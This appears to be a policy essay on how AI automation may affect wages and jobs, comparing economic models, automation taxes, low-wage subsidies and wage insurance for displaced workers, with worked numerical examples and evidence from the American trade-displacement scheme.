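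Wages peak after about 10 years, even under business as usual, if production in the model also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, with a 10% share of output. The premium on labour then disappears after about 25 years. If AI also speeds up research, however, both workers and machines become more productive, and wages can grow even after that premium has gone. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but do not combine them in one model, so they cannot say which is larger. Society could also keep labour scarce by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people.

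A wage subsidy is most promising in the case of a bout of automation, because low pay is then temporary. Support would still have to last for years. The American wage insurance scheme for workers over 50 paid out for at most two years, so payments would have ended long before wages recovered.

Korinek and Suh assume that everyone works at whatever wage the market offers, so nobody loses a job in any of these scenarios. With a minimum wage of $7.25 and a market wage of $7.13, the same collapse in the value of labour would cause mass unemployment.

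### Why comparative advantage guarantees a wage

The classic reason to expect people to keep working is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because time spent on one product is time taken from another. Benzell and Fradkin describe the same argument for AI in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*. By this reasoning, even an AI as far ahead of humans as humans are of ants could gain from trading with humans, because it would have other uses for its time.

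Suppose an hour on a powerful computer can produce either $500 worth of chip designs or 50 sets of accounts, and a person can prepare one set of accounts in an hour. Each set the computer prepares costs its owner $10 in lost chip designs. The owner therefore gains by hiring a person for less than $10 an hour, even though the computer is 50 times faster.

The $10 can change quickly.

- If the computer becomes ten times better at both jobs, the person's hour is still worth $10.
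- If it becomes ten times better at accounts alone, the person's hour is worth $1.
- If firms can add computers for $20 an hour, they keep adding them until an hour of chip design earns only $20. The person's hour is then worth 40 cents.

A person can therefore always find work at some wage if computing costs something and hiring a person costs nothing beyond the wage. This argument leaves out the price of food and rent. Real employers also have costs beyond the wage. If those costs were $1 an hour, nobody would hire the person whose work is worth 40 cents. Cass, who supports wage subsidies, accepts that nothing in economic theory guarantees everyone everywhere work that can support a family.

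### The computing cost of replacing a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turned this reasoning into a theory of wages after AGI. In the long run, a worker whose best work AI also does earns

wage = *A* × *CEU*

where *CEU*, the compute-equivalent units, is the amount of computing needed to replicate the most computing-intensive work the person can do, and *A* is the value of what one more unit of computing would produce. In the chip example, *A* is $500 an hour and *CEU* is one-fiftieth of an hour, which gives $10.

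Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality and live entertainment, does not. AI is eventually used for every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. This happens because the number of people is roughly fixed while computing keeps growing. If only people produced food, food would hold back the whole economy, and its price would rise until using AI to produce it became profitable. The result is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, even though people don't specialise in some essential job and leave the rest to AI.

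People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, which many see as the safest future for human labour, but it would pay less than *A* × *CEU* because otherwise firms would automate it. Restrepo explains that this work stays with people because so many are available to do it that wages are too low to justify using computing instead. A displaced bookkeeper might well find a job in a hotel, but the wage there would not rise with the rest of the economy.

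Restrepo is also optimistic, concluding that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they did before. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, their move would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources efficiently.

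This appears to contradict Korinek and Suh, whose workers can lose almost two-thirds of their pay. The results differ because Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing or other capital, where people produce everything with their labour alone. In the Korinek and Suh model, the wage after the collapse is what people would earn without any machines. Workers today earn far more than that because they use vehicles, buildings and electricity, and in a zone without AGI they would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, though AI could also help to expand their supply. His guarantee therefore gives present-day workers much less protection than it appears to.

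The guarantee also covers only the total. A worker whose skill is scarce today earns a premium because firms want to automate the work and cannot. Once AI can do the last of that worker's tasks, the premium disappears at once if computing is plentiful, but shrinks gradually if computing is scarce.

Restrepo also assumes that the amount of computing needed to replicate a person eventually stops falling. If better algorithms kept reducing it, *CEU* and the wage would fall too. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe the predictions as applying to a world with AGI and abundant computing, so they are more about where wages might end up than about the next few years.

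### When wages follow the price of AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model the period before AI can do everything. They distinguish three groups of workers:

- Substitutable workers, such as customer service staff and translators, do tasks that AI can also do.
- Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and are also useful elsewhere.
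- Workers specific to final goods, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

A firm can buy a unit of AI or hire a substitutable worker to do the same work, so the two must cost the same. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls and the worker's wage falls with it. This holds throughout the transition, which begins when AI is good enough to compete with these workers and ends when it has replaced all of them outside the AI industry.

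In one of the paper's examples, all three groups are the same size and the AI industry relies equally on substitutable and complementary workers. Everyone starts on the same wage, set here at $20 an hour. By the end of the transition, AI is about 1.7 times as productive as at the start.

| Group | Wage at the start | Wage at the end of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutable workers | $20 | $11 |
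| Complementary workers | $20 | $33 |
| Workers specific to final goods | $20 | $22 |

Output rises by only 10%, while substitutable workers lose 45% of their pay. By this point, these workers have all moved into the AI industry, where they test and train AI systems, and their wages start to rise with output again. AI would have to become another six times as productive for their wages to return to $20. If substitutable workers cannot help to build AI, their wages never stop falling.

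In this model, translators who retrain as engineers gain, but retraining does not close the wage gap between the two occupations. The ratio of their wages depends only on how AI is made and how productive it is, not on how many people work in each. If many translators become engineers, the supply of AI expands and its price falls, and the wages of the remaining translators fall with it.

Market power among AI companies also affects the wages of workers whom AI can replace, because these workers compete with the price of AI, not its production cost. A monopolist would charge more for AI, which would slow its adoption and protect some of these workers' pay. Competition between AI companies benefits their customers but makes these workers' wages fall faster.

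Jackson and Kanik assume that substitutable workers accept any wage, so everyone keeps a job. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) similarly describes how falling wages limit layoffs. Displaced workers compete for jobs and push wages down, which makes automation less profitable. But if wages fall almost to the cost of AI, workers keep their jobs and lose much of the income those jobs provided.

Other economists expect AI to raise wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) models AI as a kind of capital that replaces labour in some tasks but makes it more productive overall. The wage falls only if the ease of replacing labour with AI exceeds a threshold, which the paper places well above standard estimates. The model reasonably describes AI as a tool, but estimates based on earlier automation may be a poor guide to AI that can take over most of a job, which is the case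 that worries people. The model also has a single wage, so it could show a rise even if bookkeepers' wages fell sharply.

### Could cheaper AI cost fewer jobs?

The models above let wages fall and keep everyone employed. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) instead holds wages fixed and lets people lose their jobs. Its simulated labour market has 300 people and 25 firms, each starting with 8 positions. AI systems apply for jobs alongside the people. Firms hire the cheapest suitable applicant, open new positions when they expect them to be profitable, and dismiss a person if replacing them with AI saves enough to cover the cost of dismissal.

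Unemployment rose least when AI was cheapest.

| Cost of AI, relative to the human wage | Rise in unemployment | Fewer people employed | Dismissals | Positions at all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 points | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 points | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 points | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 points | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

Without AI, firms had about 250 positions. Cheap AI made it profitable to open many more, and people filled some of them. When AI cost as much as a human worker's wage, firms had no reason to dismiss anyone, but they expanded less and AI still took 38% of the jobs. AI systems applied to five firms in each period, while a person typically made about one application. Unemployment still rose by 8.5 points when each AI system made only one application, so the extra applications were not the main reason AI took jobs. AI also passed every screening,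 accepted any wage and never stopped applying.

A person can therefore pass the test, meaning that an employer would gain by hiring them, and still not get a job because AI fills the vacancy first. In that case, a higher subsidy would make the job more attractive but no easier to get.

The finding that cheaper AI eliminates fewer jobs depends heavily on customers buying much more when prices fall. In the main version, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 2%. When Fofanah changed this to 1.5%, unemployment rose by 7.2 points instead of 4.1, and at 4% it rose by only 0.7. When firms could not open new positions, it rose by 23.7 points. Fofanah also did not test AI that costs less than 70% of the human wage, whereas the $6 bookkeeping system costs 20% of a $30 wage. With a gap that large, the assumption of a fixed wage is hard to defend, since people would accept less rather than stay unemployed.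 Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

Esposito and Zhang agree that expansion is crucial, but they focus on how long it takes. In their model, automation would not reduce total hours of paid work if firms could increase production immediately. If expansion takes time, a sudden improvement in AI cuts hours by 4.6% at once. The same improvement spread over seven years, which they consider closer to the actual pace of adoption, cuts hours by at most 0.25%, and the loss disappears after about seven years. These figures are for the whole economy, so bookkeepers could lose most of their hours without changing the total if other workers gained as many. The bookkeepers would still have to find an employer willing to pay for other work they can do.

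## Can a subsidy keep people in work when AI does the job for less?

A wage subsidy paid to workers can keep them in jobs only while some employer will pay the wage floor. If AI pushes the value of a person's work below that floor, the state has to pay the employer too, and as AI gets cheaper, the state ends up covering the whole wage. Subsidies and automation taxes can also slow the spread of AI. Most economists who have calculated the best rate for an automation tax recommend a low one, which would stop automation only where it barely saves money.

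### What the subsidy becomes as wages fall

Suppose the Glasner and Ozimek schedule had no wage floor, and AI gradually reduced what employers would pay for a person's work from $12 an hour to nothing. The state would still pay 80% of the difference between that wage and the $16 target.

| Employer pays | State adds | Worker receives | State's share of the worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | $3.20 | $15.20 | 21% |
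| $8.00 | $6.40 | $14.40 | 44% |
| $3.00 | $10.40 | $13.40 | 78% |
| $0.00 | $12.80 | $12.80 | 100% |

This is generous insurance, since the employer's wage falls by $12 and the worker's income by only $2.40. At a wage of zero, the subsidy becomes a basic income conditional on attendance, paying the worker $25,600 a year for 2,000 hours at a job whose output no one will pay for.

Requiring people to work for a subsidy can do more harm than good well before the wage employers pay reaches zero. Suppose a person's work is worth $3 an hour, a subsidy of $10.40 raises their pay to $13.40, and they value an hour of free time at $5. Each hour on the job adds $3 of output but takes up $5 worth of free time. If the state instead paid them $9 an hour to stay at home, they would be 60 cents an hour better off and the state would save $1.40. But people in better jobs would also claim the $9, and requiring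 attendance stops most of them. Some people also value the company and routine of a job, which would lower the $5.

### The rule against fake jobs

Glasner and Ozimek rule out wages of $3 and $0 by requiring the employer to pay at least $7.25. They find the lowest safe floor by setting the subsidy equal to the wage. If *H* is the median hourly wage and *W* is what the employer pays, then

0.8 × (0.8*H* − *W*) = *W*

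which gives *W* = 0.356*H*, or about $7.11 when the median is $20. The federal minimum of $7.25 passes this test, but only just. Once the median rises by 2%, to about $20.40, the largest subsidy exceeds $7.25 and the test fails, unless the government raises the floor as well.

The wage floor that prevents fake jobs also excludes real ones, because no employer will pay $7.25 an hour for work worth $3. To lower the floor without allowing fake jobs, the state would have to make the subsidy less generous. If the subsidy covered half the gap between the employer's wage and $16, the lowest safe floor would be $5.33. But preventing fake jobs this way means the subsidy can never exceed the employer's wage, so someone whose work is worth $3 an hour could never take home more than $6.

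Dropping the floor would make the fake jobs described in the first section more profitable. At a reported wage of $3, the employer and the worker would have $10.40 an hour to share, compared with at most $7.00 under the floor. AI would also make fake jobs harder to detect. An inspector can ask to see a bookkeeper's accounts, but finished accounts no longer prove that a person did the work if an AI system can prepare them for a few dollars.

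### Paying the employer as well

An employer would pay the previous section's bookkeeper at most $5 an hour, because AI costs $6 and employing a person costs $1 on top of the wage. An employer-side subsidy of $2.25 would close the gap to the $7.25 wage floor, and the worker would still receive the $7.00 that the schedule adds at that wage.

| Cost of AI for the same work | Employer-side subsidy needed | As a share of the $7.25 wage | State's total cost per hour |
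|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $2.25 | 31% | $9.25 |
| $3.00 | $5.25 | 72% | $12.25 |
| $1.00 | $7.25 | 100% | $14.25 |
| $0.50 | $7.75 | 107% | $14.75 |

When AI costs $1, an employer who hires a person instead saves that $1 but spends it on the extra costs of employing them. The job adds nothing to the economy, and taxpayers pay the worker's entire $14.25.

When a subsidy exceeds the wage, the state is paying the firm to hire the person. A subsidy of $7.75 an hour covers the whole wage and puts another 50 cents towards the firm's other costs. A firm that avoided those costs by providing no desk or supervisor would make 50 cents an hour from someone who did nothing, without needing a kickback from the worker.

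Past American subsidies were much smaller. Glasner and Ozimek describe two of them. In the 1990s, employers in nine depressed areas could get a tax credit of 20% on the first $15,000 of a worker's wages. A training scheme paid half of a worker's wages for up to six months. The tax credit would give the bookkeeper's employer $1.45 an hour, which is too little even when AI costs $6. The 50% subsidy would be enough when AI costs $6, but not when it costs $3.

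### When does cheaper labour slow automation?

A firm that compares costs gives a task to AI when AI costs less than the wage plus the other costs of employing a person, minus any subsidy paid to the employer. A subsidy paid to the worker changes this comparison only if it lowers the wage. In the example town from the section on employment effects, a subsidy of $2 for every worker reduced the wage from $10 to $8.60. If employing a person costs another $1 an hour, AI must cost less than $9.60 to replace a worker, down from $11 without the subsidy.

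An AI system that costs $10 would replace the worker without the subsidy but not with it, because the subsidy lets the firm pay a lower wage. If a minimum wage of $10 stopped the wage from falling, workers would keep the whole $2 subsidy, but the firm would still automate the task. Advocates of a subsidy paid to workers therefore cannot promise both that employers will keep none of the money and that the subsidy will slow automation.

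### Why firms might automate too much

Slowing automation makes sense only if firms would otherwise do too much of it. Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would automate more than is good even for their own profits. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then spends less, which reduces sales across the industry, so most of the loss falls on the firm's rivals.

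The model has *N* identical firms. A task costs *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does, and *k* measures how quickly tasks get harder to hand over as a firm automates more of them. Each replaced worker reduces spending on the industry's products by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

where *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on those products and *η* is the share of lost pay that displaced workers regain through new jobs or transfers. Each firm bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost spending, so it automates

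(*w* − *c* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

of its tasks. The firms' combined profit is highest when each automates only (*w* − *c* − *ℓ*) / *k*.

In the paper's illustrative example, scaled here to a wage of $20 an hour, AI costs $6, workers spend half their income in the industry, displaced workers regain 30% of their pay, there are seven firms, and *k* is $20. Automating a task saves a firm $14 but reduces the industry's sales by $7, of which the firm itself loses $1. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although the firms would all do best if each automated 35%. Profits per original job are 33 cents an hour higher than with no automation, but would be $1.23 higher if each firm automated 35%. Workers' total income falls by about 45%, compared with about 25% at the lower level of automation. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70% of its tasks, twice the share that is best for them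 all.

The firms cannot solve this by agreeing to automate less, because each one does best by automating 65% whatever the others do.

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Share that is best for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Displaced workers regain 60% of lost pay | 67% | 50% |
| Tax of $6 on each hour of automated work | 35% | 35% |

A basic income does not change how much a firm gains by replacing a worker. People receive it whether or not they lose their jobs, so it adds the same amount to sales in both cases.

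Transfers to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, replace more of the lost spending. This shrinks the distortion by making automation less harmful, even though firms automate slightly more. Severance pay is different because the firm has to pay it, which makes each layoff more expensive. Only the tax removes the gap completely, by charging each firm for the $6 of sales that its rivals lose.

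An employer-side subsidy of $6 an hour for every task that people still do would affect a firm's choice in the same way as the $6 tax, though Falk and Tsoukalas do not assess a wage subsidy. For every 100 original jobs, the subsidy would cost $390 an hour, while the tax would raise $210. A worker-side subsidy would act more like wage insurance. The bookkeeper who moves from $30 an hour to $12 would earn 40% of the old pay without the subsidy and 51% with it. A displaced worker who finds no job gets no subsidy, and one who loses a subsidised job also loses the subsidy, which makes the fall in spending larger.

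The main version of the model assumes one industry, a single decision about automation, fixed wages and fixed output. It also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Relaxing some of these assumptions changes the size of the problem but doesn't remove it. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, firms in the example would automate 61% instead of 65%.

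A more serious weakness is that the model measures losses in money. At 65% automation, the industry sells the same quantity as before for $4.55 less per unit, so customers save the revenue that firms lose. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that, in a version where AI raises output, their measure understates what people gain from lower prices. The model shows convincingly that firms can damage one another's profits, but not that automation leaves the whole economy with less to consume. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, and note that displacement had not yet been large enough to show this.

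### How far should the state favour labour?

Taxes are another reason to think firms automate too much. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but taxed software and equipment at only about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose a worker costs an employer $20 an hour, of which $5 is tax, and AI does the same work for $19. The firm saves $1 an hour by switching to AI. But if the worker would have done the work for $10 and cannot find another job, the economy loses $9 an hour, because it uses $19 of computing to replace the worker.

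They calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to those rates from the tax system of the 2010s would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%, but would improve welfare by only 0.38%. If the government could not change those rates, the best policy would be an automation tax of about 10%, which would raise employment by 1.1%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%.

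This tax works because it protects only tasks where AI saves very little, so the economy gives up almost no output by leaving them to people. The $19 system saves 5%, so the tax would stop it. The $6 bookkeeping system saves far more than 10% and would still go ahead. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, assume that each newly automated task initially saves 20% of its cost, so the tax would not stop those tasks from being automated either.

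Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that displaced workers often cannot borrow. A worker whose pay will recover in five years needs money now, but firms don't consider this when they decide how fast to automate. In their model of the US economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%.

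They also compared the tax with wage supplements for displaced workers. To help the average worker in an automated occupation as much as the tax does, the government would have to pay about $20,000 per person in present value. Nationwide, this would cost far more than the US now spends on support for workers displaced by trade. The comparison understates the cost of the tax because other workers' losses do not appear in the government's budget.

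*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) finds that a government able to tax each type of worker separately could compensate the losers without taxing robots. In practice, income tax depends on how much people earn, not on what they do, so a small robot tax can reduce inequality by raising low wages before tax. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports an estimate for this tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning describes people who want a steep tax as "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The estimate uses evidence on industrial robots, which mostly replaced factory workers, so it may not apply to AI that replaces office workers.

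In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider AI that competes mainly with cognitive workers. They find that the state should at first subsidise AI and tax ordinary machinery, because AI narrows the pay gap between cognitive and manual workers. Once cognitive pay has fallen so far that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, the state should instead tax AI and subsidise manual work, with or without a basic income.

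That result supports a low-wage subsidy less than it seems. In the formal model, the reversal happens when manual workers would be tempted to work less and earn only as much as cognitive workers. This would normally mean that manual workers are the better-paid group. The subsidy encourages them to work more, and the extra manual labour lowers their pay relative to that of cognitive workers. The model also has no unemployment, so it cannot show whether the subsidy would help someone find a job.

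Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, conclude that the best robot tax is zero, because in the long run the harm from discouraging investment outweighs the benefit of reducing inequality. Based on their main simulation, they favour lower taxes on unskilled wages and especially on consumption. A tax cut for unskilled workers is close to a modest wage subsidy, so their work supports helping low-paid workers directly without penalising AI.

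| Work | Reason to tax automation | Best tax |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Existing taxes favour capital | About 10%, if other taxes stay the same |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | 5% to 7%, then falling to zero |
| Costinot and Werning | Income tax cannot target each type of worker | 1% to 3.7% |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Less inequality, but outweighed by lost investment | 0% |
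| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Firms ignore their rivals' lost sales | 100% of the AI's cost in the example |

The last figure, the $6 tax on a system that costs $6, comes from parameters chosen to illustrate the theory. The other positive rates come from models that use data on the US economy, so they are a better guide for policy today, though most of that data predates AI that can do office work. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) also favours a temporary tax, which would last only while the current generations of routine workers are still in the workforce.

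### The output lost by keeping people in old jobs

The cost of keeping a person in a job that AI could do depends on what else the person would do. A bookkeeper who stays saves the firm $6 an hour in AI costs and costs $1 an hour to employ apart from the wage, a net gain of $5. In a restaurant kitchen, the same person might add $11 an hour and also cost $1, a net gain of $10. Paying the firm to keep the bookkeeper would then cost the economy $5 an hour, or $10,000 over a 2,000-hour work year. If the bookkeeper could not find another job and valued free time at less than $5 an hour, staying would be a gain.

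A subsidy tied to the old job is hard to justify unless other jobs are scarce. An hourly subsidy for all low-paid work does less damage, because a bookkeeper who moves to a kitchen job can still receive it.

Beginners may be an exception. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior tasks give workers the experience they need for harder and better-paid ones, so automating junior tasks may disrupt how people learn skills. A temporary subsidy for junior jobs could be worth more than those jobs produce, provided that AI does not take over the senior tasks too.

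### Do labour costs change how fast firms automate?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Li and colleagues (2025), whom Falk and Tsoukalas cite, found that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invested in AI automation but not in other information technology. This suggests that firms automate partly to avoid the trouble of employing people. If so, frequent inspections attached to a subsidy could offset some of its effect. But the study concerns public scrutiny, so it does not show how firms would respond to a change in wages.

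Evidence on the price of equipment complicates the case for taxing capital. Acemoglu and colleagues report a comparison of US counties by how much their firms stood to gain from a tax break on new equipment. In counties that stood to gain more, investment rose by 3.3% more and employment by 2% more. Cheaper equipment evidently created more jobs than it destroyed, probably because much of it helps workers rather than replacing them. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' argument for taxing automation specifically. In one of their scenarios, the best policy combines an automation tax of 12.9% with a slightly lower tax on capital in general.

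To tax automation, a tax office would have to decide which software replaces workers and which helps them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the objection that automation taxes are difficult to define, administer and justify. A subsidy paid to employers for low-paid work avoids the need to define automation, because the state needs to know only wages and hours. However, it also pays for many jobs that AI does not threaten.

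## Who is losing work to AI, and which subsidy would reach them?

By late 2026, AI seemed to be reducing office work in the United States more by slowing hiring than by causing layoffs. Neither a low-wage subsidy nor wage insurance pays anything to someone who has never found a job. For well-paid workers who lose a job, wage insurance can replace far more of the lost income than a low-wage subsidy can. The American version also got people back to work sooner, although similar schemes in Canada and Germany achieved much less.

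### Who AI has affected so far

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so AI had not caused mass unemployment. But hiring had stalled, and total payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The bank thought AI was holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. By these figures AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed, but few laid-off graphic designers will move into construction.

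The shortfall in office jobs is much larger than layoffs explain. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, the two groups attributed the gap to employers not hiring, and named AI as a possible cause.

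RAISE US is not a neutral observer of job losses from AI, because it was set up to deal with them and so has a reason to look for them. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor founded it, with more than $500 million to help workers move into new careers. Some of its partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, sell AI.

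Two studies cited in Anthropic's policy framework looked at young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers in their early twenties had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, where AI can do many of the tasks. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, 2026) found signs of slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers in general.

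### How much of this did AI cause?

The Goldman Sachs count could be too high, because companies choose what to blame for a layoff, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting that sales are weak. It could also be too low, because a firm that uses AI instead of replacing people who leave has no layoff to announce.

The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. Many office employers hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which would have slowed hiring even without AI. The timing also points to other causes, since April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release and few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then.

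The evidence on young workers is more closely tied to AI because it compares occupations by how much of their work AI can do. But those occupations also differ in other ways. For example, software firms employ many workers whose jobs are exposed to AI, and they are also hurt by expensive borrowing. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), by the former White House budget official Jacob Leibenluft, describes research on the extent of job losses from AI as inconclusive and at times contradictory.

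AI has probably reduced hiring in some office occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Whether AI causes fewer hires or more layoffs matters more for choosing a subsidy than the exact size of the effect, because most proposals help people who have lost a job.

### Three people and two subsidies

Suppose AI takes over the work of two analysts who each earned $60 an hour. One finds a new job at $25 an hour and the other finds one at $12. A graduate who hoped to become an analyst finds no job. For these three people, the table compares the Glasner and Ozimek subsidy, which has a $16 target, with wage insurance that covers half the lost wages.

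| | Analyst who finds $25 | Analyst who finds $12 | Graduate without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-wage subsidy per hour | $0 | $3.20 | $0 |
| Pay including the subsidy | $25.00 | $15.20 | $0 |
| Wage insurance per hour, before caps | $17.50 | $24.00 | $0 |
| Pay including wage insurance | $42.50 | $36.00 | $0 |

The first analyst has lost 58% of their pay and gets nothing from the low-wage subsidy, because their new wage of $25 is well above the target. Wage insurance brings them back to 71% of their old wage. It is the better design for someone who falls from a high wage to a middling one, as is likely when AI takes over skilled office work.

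Caps on total payments change the comparison a great deal. The American scheme for workers who lost jobs to trade paid at most $10,000 over two years. The first analyst would reach that limit after about 14 weeks of full-time work, and the second after about 10. The cap would have to rise to $70,000 for the first analyst and $96,000 for the second to cover half their losses for the full two years.

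With the $10,000 cap, the second analyst would get more from the low-wage subsidy, which would pay $12,800 over two years of full-time work and then continue. The American scheme also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year. The first analyst earns exactly $50,000 at 2,000 hours a year, so a raise of one cent an hour would end the payments.

Without a cap, wage insurance also weakens high earners' incentive to take better-paid jobs. The analyst who takes the $12 job instead of the $25 one gives up $13 an hour in wages but only $6.50 in total pay, and might prefer the easier job. Even a job that paid nothing would bring in $30 an hour from the insurance. A scheme for well-paid workers therefore needs a cap high enough to replace a useful share of their income, and a wage floor like the one the low-wage subsidy needs to prevent fake jobs.

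While out of work, the graduate gets nothing from the low-wage subsidy or wage insurance. If the graduate takes a café job at $12, the subsidy adds $3.20, but wage insurance still adds nothing because there is no previous wage to insure. At $18, neither policy pays anything, even if the graduate would have started at $35 before AI. A basic income would reach the graduate in every case, and an employer-side subsidy for junior jobs would also reach the graduate if it led a firm to hire them.

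### Why wage insurance might shorten unemployment

Wage insurance makes low offers more attractive. If *w₀* is the old wage, *w* is the new one and *φ* is the share of the loss that the scheme covers, the worker's total pay is

*w* + *φ*(*w₀* − *w*)

An analyst with a reservation wage of $40 an hour would normally turn down any job that pays less. If the analyst's old wage was $60 and *φ* is one half, a job at $20 is enough, because the scheme adds another $20, half the gap between the two wages. Each job offer is also worth more, so the analyst has a reason to search harder.

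People may settle for bad jobs and stay in them after the payments end. But a shorter search can raise pay, because employers tend to offer lower wages to people who have been out of work for a long time. Theory does not determine which effect is larger.

### The American scheme for workers displaced by trade

The scheme belonged to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied its wage insurance, which took its permanent form in 2009. It covered half the loss, within the caps described above. The other main rules were:

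- The Department of Labor had to certify that trade had caused the layoffs at the person's workplace, either directly or through a supplier or customer.
- The worker had to be at least 50 when starting the new job.
- Eligibility lasted two years, starting when the person found a job or ran out of ordinary unemployment benefit, whichever came earlier.

Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received payments averaging about $5,600. The cap affected only 15% of recipients, but most of them had probably earned far less than the analyst. Workers under 50 could get retraining, and longer unemployment benefits if they took part in it.

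Hyman and colleagues compared people laid off just after turning 50 with people laid off somewhat younger. The two groups were similar in earnings and other respects before the layoffs, but only the older group could get wage insurance. The data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. The main comparison left out people laid off up to 18 months before their fiftieth birthday, because they could still qualify for some payments.

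Disability benefits complicate this comparison because they also become easier to get at 50 and lead some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the economists looked at workers from firms that the department had turned down for trade assistance. These workers faced the same change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

| Workers, two years after the layoff | Change in employment at age 50 |
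|---|---|
| From firms with certified layoffs | +8.8 points |
| From firms with rejected applications | −7.7 points |
| Estimated effect of wage insurance | about +16.5 points |

Nearly half of the estimated effect comes from the fall in employment in the rejected group. If disability benefits drew fewer people away from work in the certified group than in the rejected group, the estimate is too high. A check at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance stays the same, supports the method. Employment among certified workers fell at that age by about as much as it had in the rejected group at 50.

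Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the two years after a layoff, but the effect faded to zero by the end of the fourth year. Eligible workers found a job sooner but were no more likely ever to find one. Their first spell out of work was about three months shorter than the average of almost 18 months for workers just under the age limit.

Not counting the payments, eligible workers earned $18,260 more over four years than the comparison group, which earned $68,630, a difference of 27%. The estimate ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000 depending on which layoffs the economists included. About two-thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work, and most of the rest came from higher earnings among people with jobs in the fourth year.

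The results ease the worry about bad jobs. Eligible workers earned no less than others in the first full quarter of their new job, and they stayed in that job about three months longer. But they changed industry no more often than others, though supporters had hoped wage insurance would help people move into growing industries. An analyst who quickly found similar work elsewhere might lose it to AI again.

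### Did it pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues calculate that the scheme saved the government money, because the extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits were worth more than the payments. As a rough illustration, if the government taxed the extra $18,260 at 25%, it would gain about $4,600 for each eligible worker. Even if every eligible worker had received the average payment of $5,600, the government would have needed to save only $1,000 per worker in unemployment benefits to break even. A saving of that size is plausible because spells out of work were three months shorter.

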